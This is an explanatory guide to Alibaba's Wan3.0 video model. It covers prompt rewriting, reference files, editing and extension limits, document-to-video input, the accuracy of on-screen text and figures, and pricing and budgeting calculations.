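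| 30 seconds | 9.38 | 60.24 | 50.86 |

Rewriting probably matters more in long clips because a sentence may be enough for five seconds, but 30 seconds need a sequence of events. However, the last row is not directly comparable with the others. The tests of shorter clips compared ten methods, some of them weak, while the 30-second test compared only the original request, WanPE and Seedance 2.5, a rival model from ByteDance. The lack of weak methods in that comparison lowered the original request's score. The Wan team also tested its own product, though the experts did not know which method had made each video.

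Much of the benefit does not depend on WanPE. In a separate comparison, the original requests scored 23.05, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rewrites, done in the usual way, scored 39.49, and WanPE's rewrites scored 49.86 after only its first training stage. A user with a good language model could probably get part of the improvement without WanPE, although Gemini's instructions in this test were written by eight experts and went through 27 versions.

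#### Whether Wan3.0 uses WanPE

Zhu and colleagues describe Wan3.0 as a system with a prompt rewriter and a video generator, and they connect WanPE to that generator. They do not say that WanPE is the rewriter behind the public `prompt_extend` setting. It may be, since the same team built both, but Alibaba could also run a smaller or older model to save time and money. The scores therefore show how much good rewriting can improve the results of Wan3.0's generator, but customers who leave the setting on may not see the same gain.

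#### When to turn it off

Segmind recommends rewriting for prompts of under about 20 words and advises against it for detailed prompts of more than 60, but it tested the setting only on the four-word ramen prompt. In that test, rewriting gave the kitchen more detail but did not remove the cuts or show the chef's face. Zhu and colleagues found that WanPE raised the score by 18.55 points for brief ideas and by 13.45 points for requests that already described each shot, so a long prompt is not in itself a reason to turn rewriting off.

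There are still good reasons to turn `prompt_extend` off. A user who makes several clips with the same character needs the same description each time, and a rewriter may phrase it differently for every clip. Exact wording also matters when a user wants to see the effect of changing one detail. A compromise is to rewrite the prompt first, correct it by hand and then submit it with `prompt_extend` off. For this, Alibaba Cloud offers a download called wan3-pe that works inside an AI chat tool. It is probably a set of instructions for the chat model and not WanPE itself.

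### Fixed frames and reference material

A first frame sets the clip's opening image, which Alibaba Cloud promises the model will reproduce down to the pixel. This is useful when a product photograph must not change, or when a new clip has to continue from the last frame of an earlier one. Adding a last frame also sets how the clip ends. The two frames should be plausibly connected, because the model has to generate everything between them within the length of the clip.

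Reference material constrains the clip less tightly. A photograph of a woman sets her appearance, but the prompt sets where she is, what she does and when she appears. A reference video can supply a person, a camera movement or a dance, and a reference recording can supply a voice or the beat for a dance. In one of Alibaba Cloud's examples, a man from an image replaces a woman in a video and speaks a new line in the voice from an audio file.

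Users refer to files in the prompt as "Image 1", "Video 1" and "Audio 1". The API numbers each type separately, in the order the files are listed. If the user attaches an image, then a video, then another image, the third file is "Image 2". With several files, it helps to say what each one contributes, as in "the cat in Image 1 plays in the room in Image 2".

Alibaba Cloud sets these limits for reference files:

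| Type | Number | Length | Formats | Size of each file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Up to 10 | – | JPEG, PNG without transparency, BMP, WEBP | Up to 20 MB |
| Videos | Up to 5 | 1 to 15 seconds each, 15 seconds in total | MP4, MOV | Up to 100 MB |
| Audio | Up to 5 | 1 to 15 seconds each, 15 seconds in total | WAV, MP3 | Up to 15 MB |

Each side of an image must be between 240 and 8,000 pixels, and each side of a video between 240 and 4,096. The long side may be at most eight times the short one. A program can send an image directly as encoded text, but it must supply video and audio as web addresses that Alibaba's servers can reach.

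Reference videos also reduce the maximum length of the generated clip, because input and output video together may not exceed 30 seconds. A user who attaches 12 seconds of video can generate at most 18 seconds. Images and audio do not count toward this limit.

#### Why the two cannot be mixed

A request that contains both a fixed frame and a reference file fails with a message that the two modes are mutually exclusive. Even a voice recording cannot be combined with a first frame. Alibaba Cloud does not explain why, but the most likely reason is that the two are separate tasks inside the model. A fixed frame is a finished piece of the video at a known time, and the model generates the rest around it. A reference has no set time or place, so the model must infer from the prompt how to use it. Alibaba may not have trained the model to do both at once, or may have found that the results conflicted,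 for example when a character's face in the first frame differed from the face in a reference photograph.

The user can get around the restriction in two ways. The first is to attach the opening picture as a reference image and write "The video opens on the scene in Image 1". The opening should then resemble the picture, but it won't match exactly. If the first frame has to be exact, the user can combine the characters and objects into one picture with an image generator and submit that as the first frame. The model then has no reference for anything that appears only later, such as the back of a jacket.

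### Resolution, shape and length

Wan3.0's shape setting, `ratio`, has the default value "adaptive", which lets the model choose a shape that suits the attached files and the prompt. That is usually best with a first frame or an existing video, as another shape would require cropping or new picture content at the edges. For a text prompt, the user should set the shape if the clip has to fit a particular screen. Runware lists the picture sizes in pixels:

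| Shape | 480p | 720p | 1080p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16:9 | 832 × 480 | 1280 × 720 | 1920 × 1080 |
| 9:16 | 480 × 832 | 720 × 1280 | 1080 × 1920 |
| 1:1 | 624 × 624 | 960 × 960 | 1440 × 1440 |
| 4:3 | 720 × 544 | 1104 × 832 | 1648 × 1248 |
| 3:4 | 544 × 720 | 832 × 1104 | 1248 × 1648 |

Alibaba Cloud lists the extra-wide 21:9 shape among the settings for text-to-video but leaves it out of the list of output formats on the same page. Anyone who needs it can check with a short clip first.

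Runware suggests making drafts at 480p instead of the default 1080p. A draft works well for checking whether the video follows the prompt, but the final version at a higher resolution will probably be a different video, because a larger picture starts from a different grid of noise.

The user sets the clip's length as a whole number of seconds from 2 to 30, or enters −1 for smart duration. A fixed length is better for an advertising slot or a timed prompt, while smart duration is useful when the user doesn't know how long a scene should take. The API defaults to five seconds, whereas Runware defaults to smart duration.

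Setting `audio` to false produces a file without an audio track, which is useful for someone adding their own recording. Watermarking is off by default.

A seed is a number that determines the starting noise. Repeating a request with the same seed should give a similar result, which helps when comparing two prompts. Picsart warns that identical seeds do not guarantee identical videos, and Runware notes that prompt rewriting affects reproducibility. Keeping the video file is safer than relying on regenerating it.

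### Submitting the request and saving the video

The settings for the clockmaker prompt would look like this in an API request:

```json
{
  "model": "wan3.0-video",
  "input": {
    "prompt": "Overall: A realistic scene in a small clock repair shop ..."
  },
  "parameters": {
    "resolution": "720P",
    "ratio": "16:9",
    "duration": 15,
    "audio": true,
    "prompt_extend": false
  }
}
```

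The user attaches files by adding a list called `media` after the prompt, with a label and an address for each file. The program sends the request to the Alibaba server for its region, along with the customer's key and a header that turns on asynchronous processing (`X-DashScope-Async: enable`). The API rejects requests without that header.

After the server returns a task number, Alibaba Cloud suggests checking the task's status about every 15 seconds. The status changes from PENDING to RUNNING and then to SUCCEEDED or FAILED. A failed task comes with an error message. If a task seems slow, the program should keep checking rather than resubmit the request, which would create a second video. Alibaba's newer Python software can submit the request and wait for the result in a single command.

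A successful task returns a link to an MP4 file. The link and the task number expire after 24 hours. After that, the status is UNKNOWN and the user can no longer retrieve the video, so a program should download each file as soon as it is ready. Each task produces one video, so a user who wants to choose between several versions has to submit several requests.

### Editing a video

To edit a video, the user attaches it and describes the change. Alibaba Cloud's examples include removing an object, changing the lighting and replacing a line of dialogue. The user can also attach reference images. In one example, the model takes two hats and a denim shirt from three photographs and puts them on the people in a video.

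According to Alibaba, anything the prompt does not mention stays the same. The hat example still ends with an instruction not to change the movements, the other clothes or the rest of the scene. Including such an instruction is sensible because the model generates a new video and could alter other details.

For edits, Alibaba recommends setting the shape to adaptive and the duration to −1, which keeps the shape and length of the original video. The default duration of five seconds could cut a longer video short. The original and the edited video can together last at most 30 seconds, so the longest clip a user can edit in full is 15 seconds.

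### Extending a video

The model can add footage after the end of a clip, before its start or on both sides. In Alibaba's documentation, "backward" extension adds footage after the last frame and "forward" extension adds it before the first, which is the opposite of what many English speakers would expect. A prompt such as "Continue Video 1 after its last frame" is less ambiguous.

The length limit is stricter than it first appears. The output of an extension contains the original clip as well as the new footage, and the original also counts as input. For a clip of $L$ seconds with $E$ seconds of new footage, the input is $L$ and the output is $L + E$, so

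$$L + (L + E) \le 30, \qquad \text{or} \qquad 2L + E \le 30.$$

Alibaba Cloud's guide confirms both parts of this calculation. To add 2 seconds to a 5-second clip, users set the duration to 7, and the input and output can total at most 30 seconds.

| Original clip | Most that can be added | Length of the result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 20 seconds | 25 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 20 seconds |
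| 12 seconds | 6 seconds | 18 seconds |
| 15 seconds | None | 15 seconds |

If the user extends a clip on both sides, $E$ is the total of the two additions. Each extra second of original footage reduces the new footage available by two seconds, so it is better to submit only as much as the model needs to continue the scene. Trimming the original also saves money where the seller charges for input video by the second, as EvoLink does according to the pricing rules in its *Wan3.0 Text-to-Video 文生视频*.

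Trimming also lets the user continue a clip that is too long to submit. The user can trim a finished 30-second video to its last 5 seconds, extend those by 20 seconds, and join the new footage to the original in an editing program to make a 50-second video. The model receives only those 5 seconds, so a character who left the picture earlier may return with a different face or coat unless the user attaches a reference image.

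## Turning slides, spreadsheets and webpages into video

Wan3.0 can make a video from a slide deck, report or webpage when given the file or web address. With most video models, somebody first has to turn that material into a script and a prompt. Companies that want a product video often already have the content in one of these forms, and eWeek wrote in *Alibaba’s Wan3.0 Generates 30-Second AI Videos From Documents* (2026) that this could be one of the model's most commercially useful features.

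Alibaba allows documents of up to 50 pages and videos of up to 30 seconds, so a 50-page document gets at most 0.6 seconds per page. The result is therefore not a page-by-page presentation, and Atlas Cloud's *Wan 3.0 Document to Video* compares it to a trailer.

### Files and links

A request can include one file or one link, but not both. Alibaba Cloud limits files to 100 MB, and limits PDF, Word, PowerPoint, Keynote and Pages files to 50 pages. Spreadsheets and text files have no page limit. A file within these limits may still contain far more than the model can use in 30 seconds of video.

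The lists of accepted formats differ. Runware's *Document and web inputs with Wan 3.0*, a guide from the reseller, omits PDF and plain text, while Alibaba's newer list omits Apple's formats:

| List | Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Markdown | PDF, plain text | Keynote, Pages, Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud's API reference, August | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Alibaba Cloud's user guide, November | Listed | Listed | Not listed |
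| Runware | Listed | Not listed | Listed |

Alibaba may have dropped the Apple formats or just left them out of the guide. Exporting the file to Word, Excel or PowerPoint avoids this uncertainty, because all three lists include those formats.

In the API, the user adds the source to the `media` list with the label `file` or `link`. Documents can't be sent as encoded text, as images can, so the user has to give a public or temporary web address from which Alibaba's servers can fetch the file. For unpublished accounts or customer data, a temporary address is safer than a public one. Atlas Cloud advises checking company policy before uploading internal documents.

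Runware warns that the model can read only public webpages, not those behind a login or a paywall. If a page is restricted, the user can save its content as a document instead, provided they have the right to use it.

Users can attach reference images, videos and audio to a document, such as a product photograph to go with the slides, but they can't combine a document with a fixed first or last frame.

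### How the model reads a document

Alibaba Cloud says only that the model automatically understands the file's content and generates a video. The company has not explained whether the model uses only the text or also the pictures, charts and page layout. It is also unclear how the model handles speaker notes, hidden columns and formulas, or whether it processes the later pages of a 50-page file as thoroughly as the early ones.

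A language model probably reads the source and writes a description for the video generator. If so, the language model can copy or calculate a number incorrectly, or the generator can draw it incorrectly. The user can't easily tell which happened, because the API doesn't return the description.

Alibaba's sample requests with documents all leave prompt rewriting on. It is unknown whether turning it off would also change how the model reads the document, so leaving it on is safer unless a test shows equally good results without it.

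Resellers have given more detailed explanations, but with little evidence. One Atlas Cloud page says that slide headings and the order of bullet points map directly to scenes. The company's article on document input concluded that the model does not turn slide 3 into shot 3, and this account is more credible because it is based on finished videos. Scenario, another reseller, wrote that adding a link turns on a "thinking mode", but this is weak evidence because the same page wrongly describes Wan3.0 as openly licensed.

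Runware believes the model uses headings, lists and section breaks to organise the video. That is plausible, since language models handle well-structured text easily, but Runware did not compare a structured document with an unstructured version of it.

### Preparing the source and the prompt

It helps to shorten the source before uploading it. Atlas Cloud's *Wan 3.0 for Enterprise Workflow* recommends reducing a slide deck to a brief of under 180 words. The brief contains the product's name, the audience, three messages, the visual tone, the scenes to show, any claims to avoid and the closing line. Somebody should check the brief against the original deck before using it, especially if a language model wrote it.

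The prompt should then name the three or four points to show. Runware found that this works better than asking the model to summarise a page. The prompt also has to direct the camera, light and sound, as in any other request. For a notice about a museum's evening openings, the source could be a short Markdown file:

> \# Harbour Museum: evening openings
>
> \- From 5 March, the museum stays open until 9 p.m. on Thursdays.
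>
> \- Entry after 6 p.m. costs £4.
>
> \- The café serves hot food until 8 p.m.
>
> \- The last evening opening is on 25 June.

The prompt to go with it could be:

> Make a 15-second film from the attached notice for people who live near the museum. Show visitors arriving at dusk, a quiet gallery and then the café. Use warm evening light, slow camera movements and soft piano music. End on a plain dark background with the words "Thursdays until 9 p.m." in large white letters. Do not include any other on-screen text or any dialogue.

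The video has to show only one line of text correctly, and the prompt includes its exact wording. The price and the dates can go in the text published next to the video, where they are easy to read and to correct.

The user should pause the finished video wherever a word or number appears and compare it with the source. Listening to the narration separately also helps, because a spoken figure can differ from the one on screen.

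### Do the published examples show that the model can read?

Runware's main example turns a Markdown recipe for beef tacos, which lists the ingredients and three steps, into a 15-second overhead shot of the cooking. Runware reports that the model took the six seasonings and the order of the steps from the file. But Runware's prompt also named all six seasonings and described the steps in order, so the model could have made the same video without the file.

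The prompt does leave out a step in the recipe, which is heating oil in the pan before adding the beef. A video that showed the oil would have been slightly better evidence, although most videos of frying beef would probably show it anyway. Runware's second recipe, for a raspberry gin and tonic, has the same problem, because the prompt repeats everything from the eight raspberries to the final splash of tonic.

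Runware's three webpage examples are no more conclusive:

- From the Eiffel Tower's official site, it made a 12-second film with a daylight view, a couple walking under the tower and the lights at night.
- From a NASA page on Apollo 11, it made a 15-second film of the launch, the spacecraft in orbit and an astronaut stepping onto the Moon.
- From UNESCO's page on Japanese food culture, it made a 12-second film of a chef preparing sushi.

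Each prompt described the shots in detail, and the subjects are so well known that a video model would have been trained on many pictures of them. All five of Runware's prompts asked for no on-screen text, so they do not test lettering either. They are still useful as examples of how to choose a few filmable moments from a long page. Runware sells access to Wan3.0 and had no reason to publish failed results.

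In two of Alibaba Cloud's examples, the prompt leaves more of the video's content to the source document. One gives the model an encyclopedia article about Wang Wei, a Tang dynasty poet, and asks for an animated video that explains to first graders who he was. The prompt contains no facts about his life. But Wang Wei is famous in China, so the language model's training data may already have included facts about him.

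The other example is an advertisement based on a slide deck for smart glasses. The prompt calls for the product's "core parameter information" and slogan but doesn't state them, so the model would have to find them in the slides. Atlas Cloud describes a similar test, which it attributes to AI-Driven Lab, using an eight-page product deck that also featured glasses. The video correctly showed the figures 45 grams, 12 hours and 55 degrees, and the slogan had no wrong characters. If the tester's prompt left out the figures, as Alibaba's did, this is the best available evidence that Wan3.0 can extract facts from slides. However, the glasses changed shape twice during the clip, which would be a serious fault in an advertisement for them.

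For a clearer test, a user can write a one-page document about an invented product, with a name and three unusual numbers, then ask for a video that shows these details without repeating them in the prompt. If they appear, the user can change one number in the document and try again. The new video should show the new number in place of the old one.

### Alibaba's sales spreadsheet

Alibaba's most ambitious example turns a spreadsheet of online sales into a 22-second video with animated charts, music and a narrator. The sheet covers gross merchandise value (GMV), the total value of goods sold, for January to June 2026. The prompt contains nearly all of the data:

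| Market | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Half-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southeast Asia | 580 | 640 | 750 | 880 | 1,050 | 1,280 | 5,180 |
| North America | 420 | 480 | 560 | 680 | 860 | 1,260 | 4,260 |
| Europe | 580 | 610 | 680 | 750 | 830 | 920 | 4,370 |
| Total | 1,580 | 1,730 | 1,990 | 2,310 | 2,740 | 3,460 | 13,810 |

The prompt gives both the cell and its value, such as "B4=$580", for everything except the totals for February to May, which are the sums of the three markets. It also supplies the correct growth rates for North America. The example therefore tests whether the model can draw the numbers it has been given, not whether it can read a spreadsheet or calculate from one.

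#### Mistakes in the prompt

The video opens with January's total on the left, June's on the right and the caption "Monthly GMV Growth". A tag below them shows +45.7%. But the growth between the two numbers is

$$\frac{3{,}460 - 1{,}580}{1{,}580} = 119.0\%.$$

The prompt takes 45.7% from cell H8 and describes it only as "H1 overall growth", with H1 meaning the first half of the year. The figure does match a different calculation, which compares the average month with January:

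$$\frac{13{,}810 / 6}{1{,}580} - 1 = 45.7\%.$$

This is probably where it came from, since a match to one decimal place is unlikely to be a coincidence. Alibaba doesn't show the formula, so the cell could instead contain something else, such as growth over the previous year. Either way, the tag is misleading where it is, because viewers will read it as the growth from the left-hand number to the right-hand one, which is actually +119%.

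The units don't match either, since the screen shows "$1,580" while the narrator says 15.8 million dollars. Both can be right only if the cells are in units of $10,000, which is a natural unit in Chinese (万). The final total confirms this, because 13,810 × $10,000 is $138.1 million. The labels understate sales by a factor of 10,000 and should be "$15.8M" and "$34.6M".

The narration is also too long. It has about 59 words, and the prompt specifies 2.5 words a second, so it would take about 23.6 seconds in a 22-second video. Numbers make it longer, since "15.8" is counted here as one word but spoken as three. The prompt also requires a second of silence at the end. The model has to speak faster, drop words or make the video longer.

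The prompt also refers to three reference images for the style of the charts, but the guide lists only the spreadsheet as input. Anyone who copies the prompt will need to attach suitable images or delete the references to them.

#### What the finished video showed

Atlas Cloud took 12 evenly spaced frames from Alibaba's demonstration video and read all the text in them. The video lasted 23.04 seconds, about a second more than the prompt requested. Alibaba may have used a slightly different prompt or sheet, but the opening figures matched those in the guide.

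Four seconds in, everything was as specified. The frame showed $1,580, $3,460, the caption and the +45.7% tag, all cleanly drawn.

The charts were much worse. At 12 seconds, the legend of the line chart had merged two markets into "Southeasta North America" and then listed North America again. The vertical axis had evenly spaced marks at 30, 60 and 70. The labels on the top line began at $330 and $335 and ended at $3,970 and $3,880. The bar chart had four bars instead of six, next to five growth rates. The ring chart at the end had "$89,7M" in the middle instead of the $138.1M specified in the guide's prompt.

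Some of the numbers in the charts were wrong, although Atlas Cloud concluded from the same evidence that the values survived and only the drawing of the charts failed. One market can't have sold $3,880 in a month when the total for all markets peaked at $3,460. The half-year total can't be 89.7 million either. If sales started at 15.8 million in January, never fell below that and reached 34.6 million in June, they came to at least 5 × 15.8 + 34.6 = 113.6 million.

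A better explanation is that the model rendered a few numbers in large type well but many in small type badly. In the guide's prompt, the opening segment has three figures. The line chart then needs 18 data labels plus an axis and a legend, and the bar chart needs 12 more figures. In a design like that of Wan2.1, one token covers 16 by 16 pixels over four frames, so a label 24 pixels high is one and a half tokens tall. The generator therefore has very little room to form each digit, and must do so while the digits move.

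Atlas Cloud also missed the growth error. It checked that +45.7% matched the sheet, then captioned its own version of the video as growth "from $1,580 to $3,460, up 45.7%". Checking the video's text against the source is necessary but doesn't catch mistakes in the source, so someone also has to recalculate the figures.

#### A simpler version

The story in the sheet needs only a few numbers. This prompt would fit it into 15 seconds:

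> Overall: White background, large dark grey sans-serif lettering, fixed camera, light upbeat music, calm female narrator. No charts, axes, legend or other text.
>
> Shot 1 [0–5 s]: "$15.8M" on the left with "January" below it, and "$34.6M" on the right with "June" below it. The narrator says: "Monthly sales more than doubled between January and June."
>
> Shot 2 [5–10 s]: "North America" with "+200%" below it. The narrator says: "North America grew fastest. Its sales tripled."
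>
> Shot 3 [10–15 s]: "$138.1M" with "Total sales, January to June" below it. The narrator says: "In total, we sold 138 million dollars' worth of goods."

The user doesn't need to attach the spreadsheet, since the prompt contains every figure. Leaving it out also keeps the rest of the sheet off Alibaba's servers. The user still needs to check the figures in the finished video, but there are only four.

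### How reliable on-screen text is

No published benchmark of charts or document input seems to include Wan3.0. Even for plain text, systematic testing began late. *T2VTextBench* (Guo, Huo and colleagues, 2025) described video models' ability to render exact captions and formulas as largely untested, and introduced a benchmark in which people judge the lettering. The paper came out more than a year before Wan3.0.

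On the second day of the beta, the Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported that Wan3.0's text accuracy and sound quality could both be improved, in an otherwise favourable article, *阿里视频大模型Wan3.0开启公测* (2026). According to TechNode, Alibaba's list of improvements made by the formal launch included sound but not text. Text accuracy may have benefited from the general work on following instructions, but Alibaba did not claim that it had.

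Atlas Cloud's advice is also informative because the company gave it both before and after it gained an incentive to promote Wan3.0. When it examined the spreadsheet demonstration, it could not yet offer Wan3.0 and was promoting other models as a substitute. It later promoted Wan3.0 on its own platform in a guide for businesses, but still told customers to keep exact numbers, legal wording and subtitles out of the generated picture and add them afterwards.

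### What to check

| Problem | How it can happen | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong numbers | The model copies a figure incorrectly, or the source contains a mistake | Compare each figure with the source and recalculate totals and percentages |
| Mismatched units | The screen shows the raw cell value while the narrator uses millions | Write the full label in the prompt, such as "$15.8M" |
| Garbled text | Letters are small, crowded or moving | Use a few large words and add the rest in an editing program |
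| Invented charts | The model draws bars, lines or axes that look right but don't fit the data | Ask for no charts and add real ones later |
| Missing caveats | A short video has no time for footnotes and exceptions | List the essential caveats before generating the video, and put them in a caption |
| Changed webpage | The page's owner edits it between the user's check and the request | Save the page as a document and submit that |

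Missing caveats are the easiest errors to overlook because nothing on screen looks wrong. At 2.5 words a second, a 30-second video has time for 75 spoken words, much less than a page of an ordinary report. A caveat such as "preliminary figures, excluding returns" takes about two seconds, and the model may leave it out even if it is prominent in the source. Without it, a careful report can become a misleading advertisement, so somebody who knows the subject should approve any video made from medical, financial or legal material.

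Runware points out that the model reads whatever is on a webpage at the time of the request, so a shop could regenerate a product video after each update and get the current details. However, two identical requests can produce videos with different facts if the page changes between them. Using a document instead fixes the version, and the user can keep a copy to show what the video was based on.

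If one number in the video is wrong, covering it with correct text in an editing program is usually quicker than generating the video again. It also leaves the rest of the video unchanged, whereas a new version may contain a different mistake.

### Other ways to make the video

When accurate numbers matter most, ordinary charting or presentation software is the better choice. A spreadsheet program calculates the height of every bar from the data, so the chart matches the figures. PowerPoint can animate the chart and export the slides as a video. If a number changes, the user corrects one cell and exports again.

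Wan3.0 can generate an opening scene, a product shot or a quiet background with empty space in the middle. The user then places the real chart on top in an editing program, which keeps the figures exact.

A narrated slideshow is usually more suitable for explaining a long document. NotebookLM, Google's tool for working with a user's own documents, can turn them into a video of several minutes in which a synthetic voice talks through a series of slides. That leaves room for definitions, reasons and exceptions. Because an AI system chooses the content and makes the slides, the user has to check them too, but text on a still slide is easier to read and check than moving text.

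Atlas Cloud's article describes several commercial tools of this kind. Kapwing puts a document's text on a timeline, Pictory matches a script with stock footage, and Powtoon uses animated templates and can add a presenter. None of them has Wan3.0's 30-second limit. Wan3.0 can imitate the format. In an Alibaba demonstration, it turned a webpage about quantum mechanics into a video of a presenter with captions, but the video reached the limit at 30.02 seconds.

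Another option is to create the lettering with an image model. Atlas Cloud used OpenAI's image generator, GPT Image 2, to make a still with the title and sales figures, then animated it with Wan2.7, prompting the model to keep the lettering stable and the camera locked. Every figure in the clip was correct, including one that wasn't in the still, although the clip lasted 5 seconds instead of the requested 10. This was a single test with few numbers and no axes. The method should also work in Wan3.0, which accepts a first frame, but the user then can't attach the document and has to put its content into the picture and the prompt.

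| Aim | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| An advertisement or a short introduction based on a brief | Wan3.0 with a document or link |
| A mood film about a place, event or recipe | Wan3.0, often with a prompt alone |
| One or two large figures in a moving scene | A still with the lettering, animated from the first frame |
| Charts, prices or results that must be exact | Charting or presentation software, with generated footage around it if wanted |
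| An explanation of a long report or a training course | Narrated slides |
| A page whose content changes every week | Wan3.0 with a link, if somebody checks each new video |

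## What a finished video costs and how long it takes

Alibaba charges for Wan3.0 per second of video, at a rate that depends on the resolution and on whether the user chooses Standard or the faster Prime. The dollar prices below come from DataNorth's *Alibaba launches Wan3.0 video model*, and the yuan prices from Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing*.

| Price per second | 480p | 720p | 1080p |
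|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, in dollars | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| Prime, in dollars | $0.068 | $0.14 | $0.28 |
| Standard, in China | 0.3 yuan | 0.6 yuan | 1.2 yuan |
| Prime, in China | 0.45 yuan | 0.9 yuan | 1.8 yuan |

These are API prices, and the Wan website and apps may charge differently. The price per second is the same for a 30-second clip as for a 2-second one, even though longer clips probably take more computing power per second of video.

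### Discounts and regional prices

At the formal launch, 凤凰网科技 reported a 30% discount from 24 August to 23 September. It applied only to Standard, according to 文少, and lowered the Chinese prices to 0.21, 0.42 and 0.84 yuan. The same discount on the dollar prices gives $0.035, $0.07 and $0.14.

On 27 November, after the offer's announced end, Alibaba Cloud still listed a "limited-time" 30% discount on Standard in every region, with no new end date. Customers in December 2026 will therefore probably pay the lower price, but budgeting with the list price is safer because Alibaba could end the discount at any time. Alibaba's page showed no discount on Prime.

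The price also depends on the region that handles the request. In Singapore, Standard costs 1.49884 yuan a second at 1080p before the discount. In Beijing, Hong Kong, Tokyo, Frankfurt and Virginia it costs 1.2 yuan, 20% less. The dollar prices are almost certainly the Singapore ones, since all three Standard prices there equal the dollar price multiplied by 7.4942. At that exchange rate, 1.2 yuan is about $0.16, so an American customer may pay less in Virginia than the usual $0.20. Alibaba labels the Singapore service "International" and the other regions outside mainland China "Global". A company with rules about where its data may go should find out what these labels mean before choosing the cheaper region.

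Resellers set their own discounts. In September, OpenRouter, which sells many developers' models through one account, offered Standard at 15% off, half Alibaba's own discount at the time. In early December, OpenRouter's *Alibaba* (2026) listed Prime at 30% off, from $0.0476 a second. That is slightly below Standard's list price at 480p, but customers can't edit videos with Prime on OpenRouter, which offers it only for text prompts and first frames.

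### What Alibaba charges for

DataNorth gives the prices per second of output, which is correct for a clip made from a prompt but too low for an edit. Alibaba Cloud also counts any video the user supplies:

$$\text{billed seconds} = \text{seconds of input video} + \text{seconds of output video}$$

The output resolution sets the rate for both. The formula has no term for images, audio or documents, and the reseller EvoLink says that reference images, audio, files and links are free. Turning the sound off does not lower the price.

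The input rule makes Wan3.0 more expensive than its predecessor, Wan2.7, for some clips made from a reference video. Alibaba bills Wan2.7 users for at most 5 seconds of the reference. A 10-second clip at 1080p based on a 12-second dance video is therefore billed as 15 seconds on Wan2.7 and costs 15 yuan. On Wan3.0, the same request is billed as 22 seconds and costs 26.4 yuan at the list price, or about 18.5 yuan with the discount. For a clip made from a prompt alone, the two models have the same list price at 720p, and Wan3.0 costs 20% more at 1080p.

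Alibaba doesn't charge for requests that return no video, but it charges full price for a video with visual errors, such as an actor with three hands. It offers no free allowance in any region.

Two settings can make the bill unexpectedly high. Alibaba's API defaults to 1080p, which costs four times as much as 480p. With smart duration, the user doesn't know the price in advance. EvoLink therefore reserves enough credit for 30 seconds and refunds what isn't used, so a customer with a small balance may have to set a fixed length.

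### Clips, edits and extensions

These are the costs of some typical requests at 1080p:

| Request | Billed seconds | Standard, list price | Standard, 30% off | Prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-second clip from a prompt, with or without reference images | 30 | $6.00 | $4.20 | $8.40 |
| Edit of a 10-second clip | 10 + 10 = 20 | $4.00 | $2.80 | $5.60 |
| 20 seconds added to a 5-second clip | 5 + 25 = 30 | $6.00 | $4.20 | $8.40 |
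| 10 seconds added to a 10-second clip | 10 + 20 = 30 | $6.00 | $4.20 | $8.40 |

An edit costs twice as much as a new clip of the same length. If a short shot goes wrong and you don't need to keep any of it, generating it again is cheaper than editing it.

Extensions are the worst value, because the user pays for the original footage twice. In the last row, 10 seconds of new footage cost $6, or $0.60 a second. A cheaper way to continue a scene is to use the clip's last frame as the first frame of a new one. Images are free, so 20 new seconds cost $4, or $0.20 a second. The join may be more noticeable, though, because a still image doesn't capture how people were moving or what their voices sounded like.

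### An advertisement that takes several attempts

The price of one clip is often a small part of the cost of a finished video, because the user may reject several versions. If each attempt costs *c* and a share *p* of attempts are usable, the expected cost is

$$\text{expected cost} = \frac{c}{p}$$

For a 30-second advertisement at 1080p, *c* is $6 on Standard at the list price. If one attempt in four is usable, the average cost is 6 / 0.25 = $24. That is an average over many advertisements, and a single one can easily cost more. After four attempts there is still a 32% chance (0.75 to the fourth power) that none is usable. The last column below shows how much to set aside for at least a 90% chance of success:

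| Usable share | Average attempts | Average cost | Budget for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 4 | 1.3 | $8 | $12 (2 attempts) |
| 1 in 2 | 2 | $12 | $24 (4 attempts) |
| 1 in 4 | 4 | $24 | $54 (9 attempts) |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | $60 | $132 (22 attempts) |

The share of Wan3.0 clips that are usable is not public. 文少 reported that companies that tested the model thought it could produce a 30-second car chase without repeated attempts, but gave no count of attempts or rejections. The share depends heavily on the job. A mood film of a harbour at dusk can go wrong in fewer ways than an advertisement in which a product must keep its exact shape while an actor names it. Users can best estimate the share by recording how many of their own first ten or twenty clips are usable.

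The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. If the prompt is the problem, for instance because it includes too many events, further attempts will probably fail the same way. After two or three similar failures, it makes more sense to change the prompt than to pay for another attempt.

#### One long clip or several short ones

A long clip is more likely than a short one to contain a mistake. Suppose an advertisement has six 5-second shots, and each shot independently has an 80% chance of being good. If the user generates them together as one 30-second clip for $6, all six are good in only 0.8⁶ = 26% of attempts, so a flawless clip costs about $23 on average. If the user generates each shot separately for $1, they only have to repeat the bad ones, and the average total cost is 6 × $1 / 0.8 = $7.50.

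This overstates the advantage of short clips, because mistakes in one clip are often related, and the actor's face, the light and the voice have to match across separate clips. Reference images help with matching and are free. A reasonable compromise is to generate the whole 30 seconds, keep the good shots, and replace one or two bad ones with 5-second clips.

### Drafting at 480p

A 30-second clip costs $1.50 at 480p and $6 at 1080p, so four 480p drafts cost as much as one 1080p clip. If the user could pick the best of four drafts and get the same video at 1080p, the total would be $12 instead of the $24 for four 1080p clips.

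But the 1080p run will probably produce a different video, which may have faults that the draft didn't have. Drafts save money only if they help the user write a better prompt:

$$\text{expected cost} = n \times 1.50 + \frac{6}{p_{\text{new}}}$$

Here *n* is the number of drafts and *p*<sub>new</sub> is the share of 1080p attempts that are usable with the improved prompt. If one attempt in four was usable before, and four drafts raise the share to one in two, the total falls from $24 to $18. If the drafts don't raise the share, the total rises to $30. Four drafts save money if they raise the share above one in three.

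Drafts are therefore most useful when the prompt is new and the mistakes are large, such as a missing shot or a line of dialogue given to the wrong person. They are less useful for judging small lettering or distant faces, which may look bad at 480p but acceptable at 1080p.

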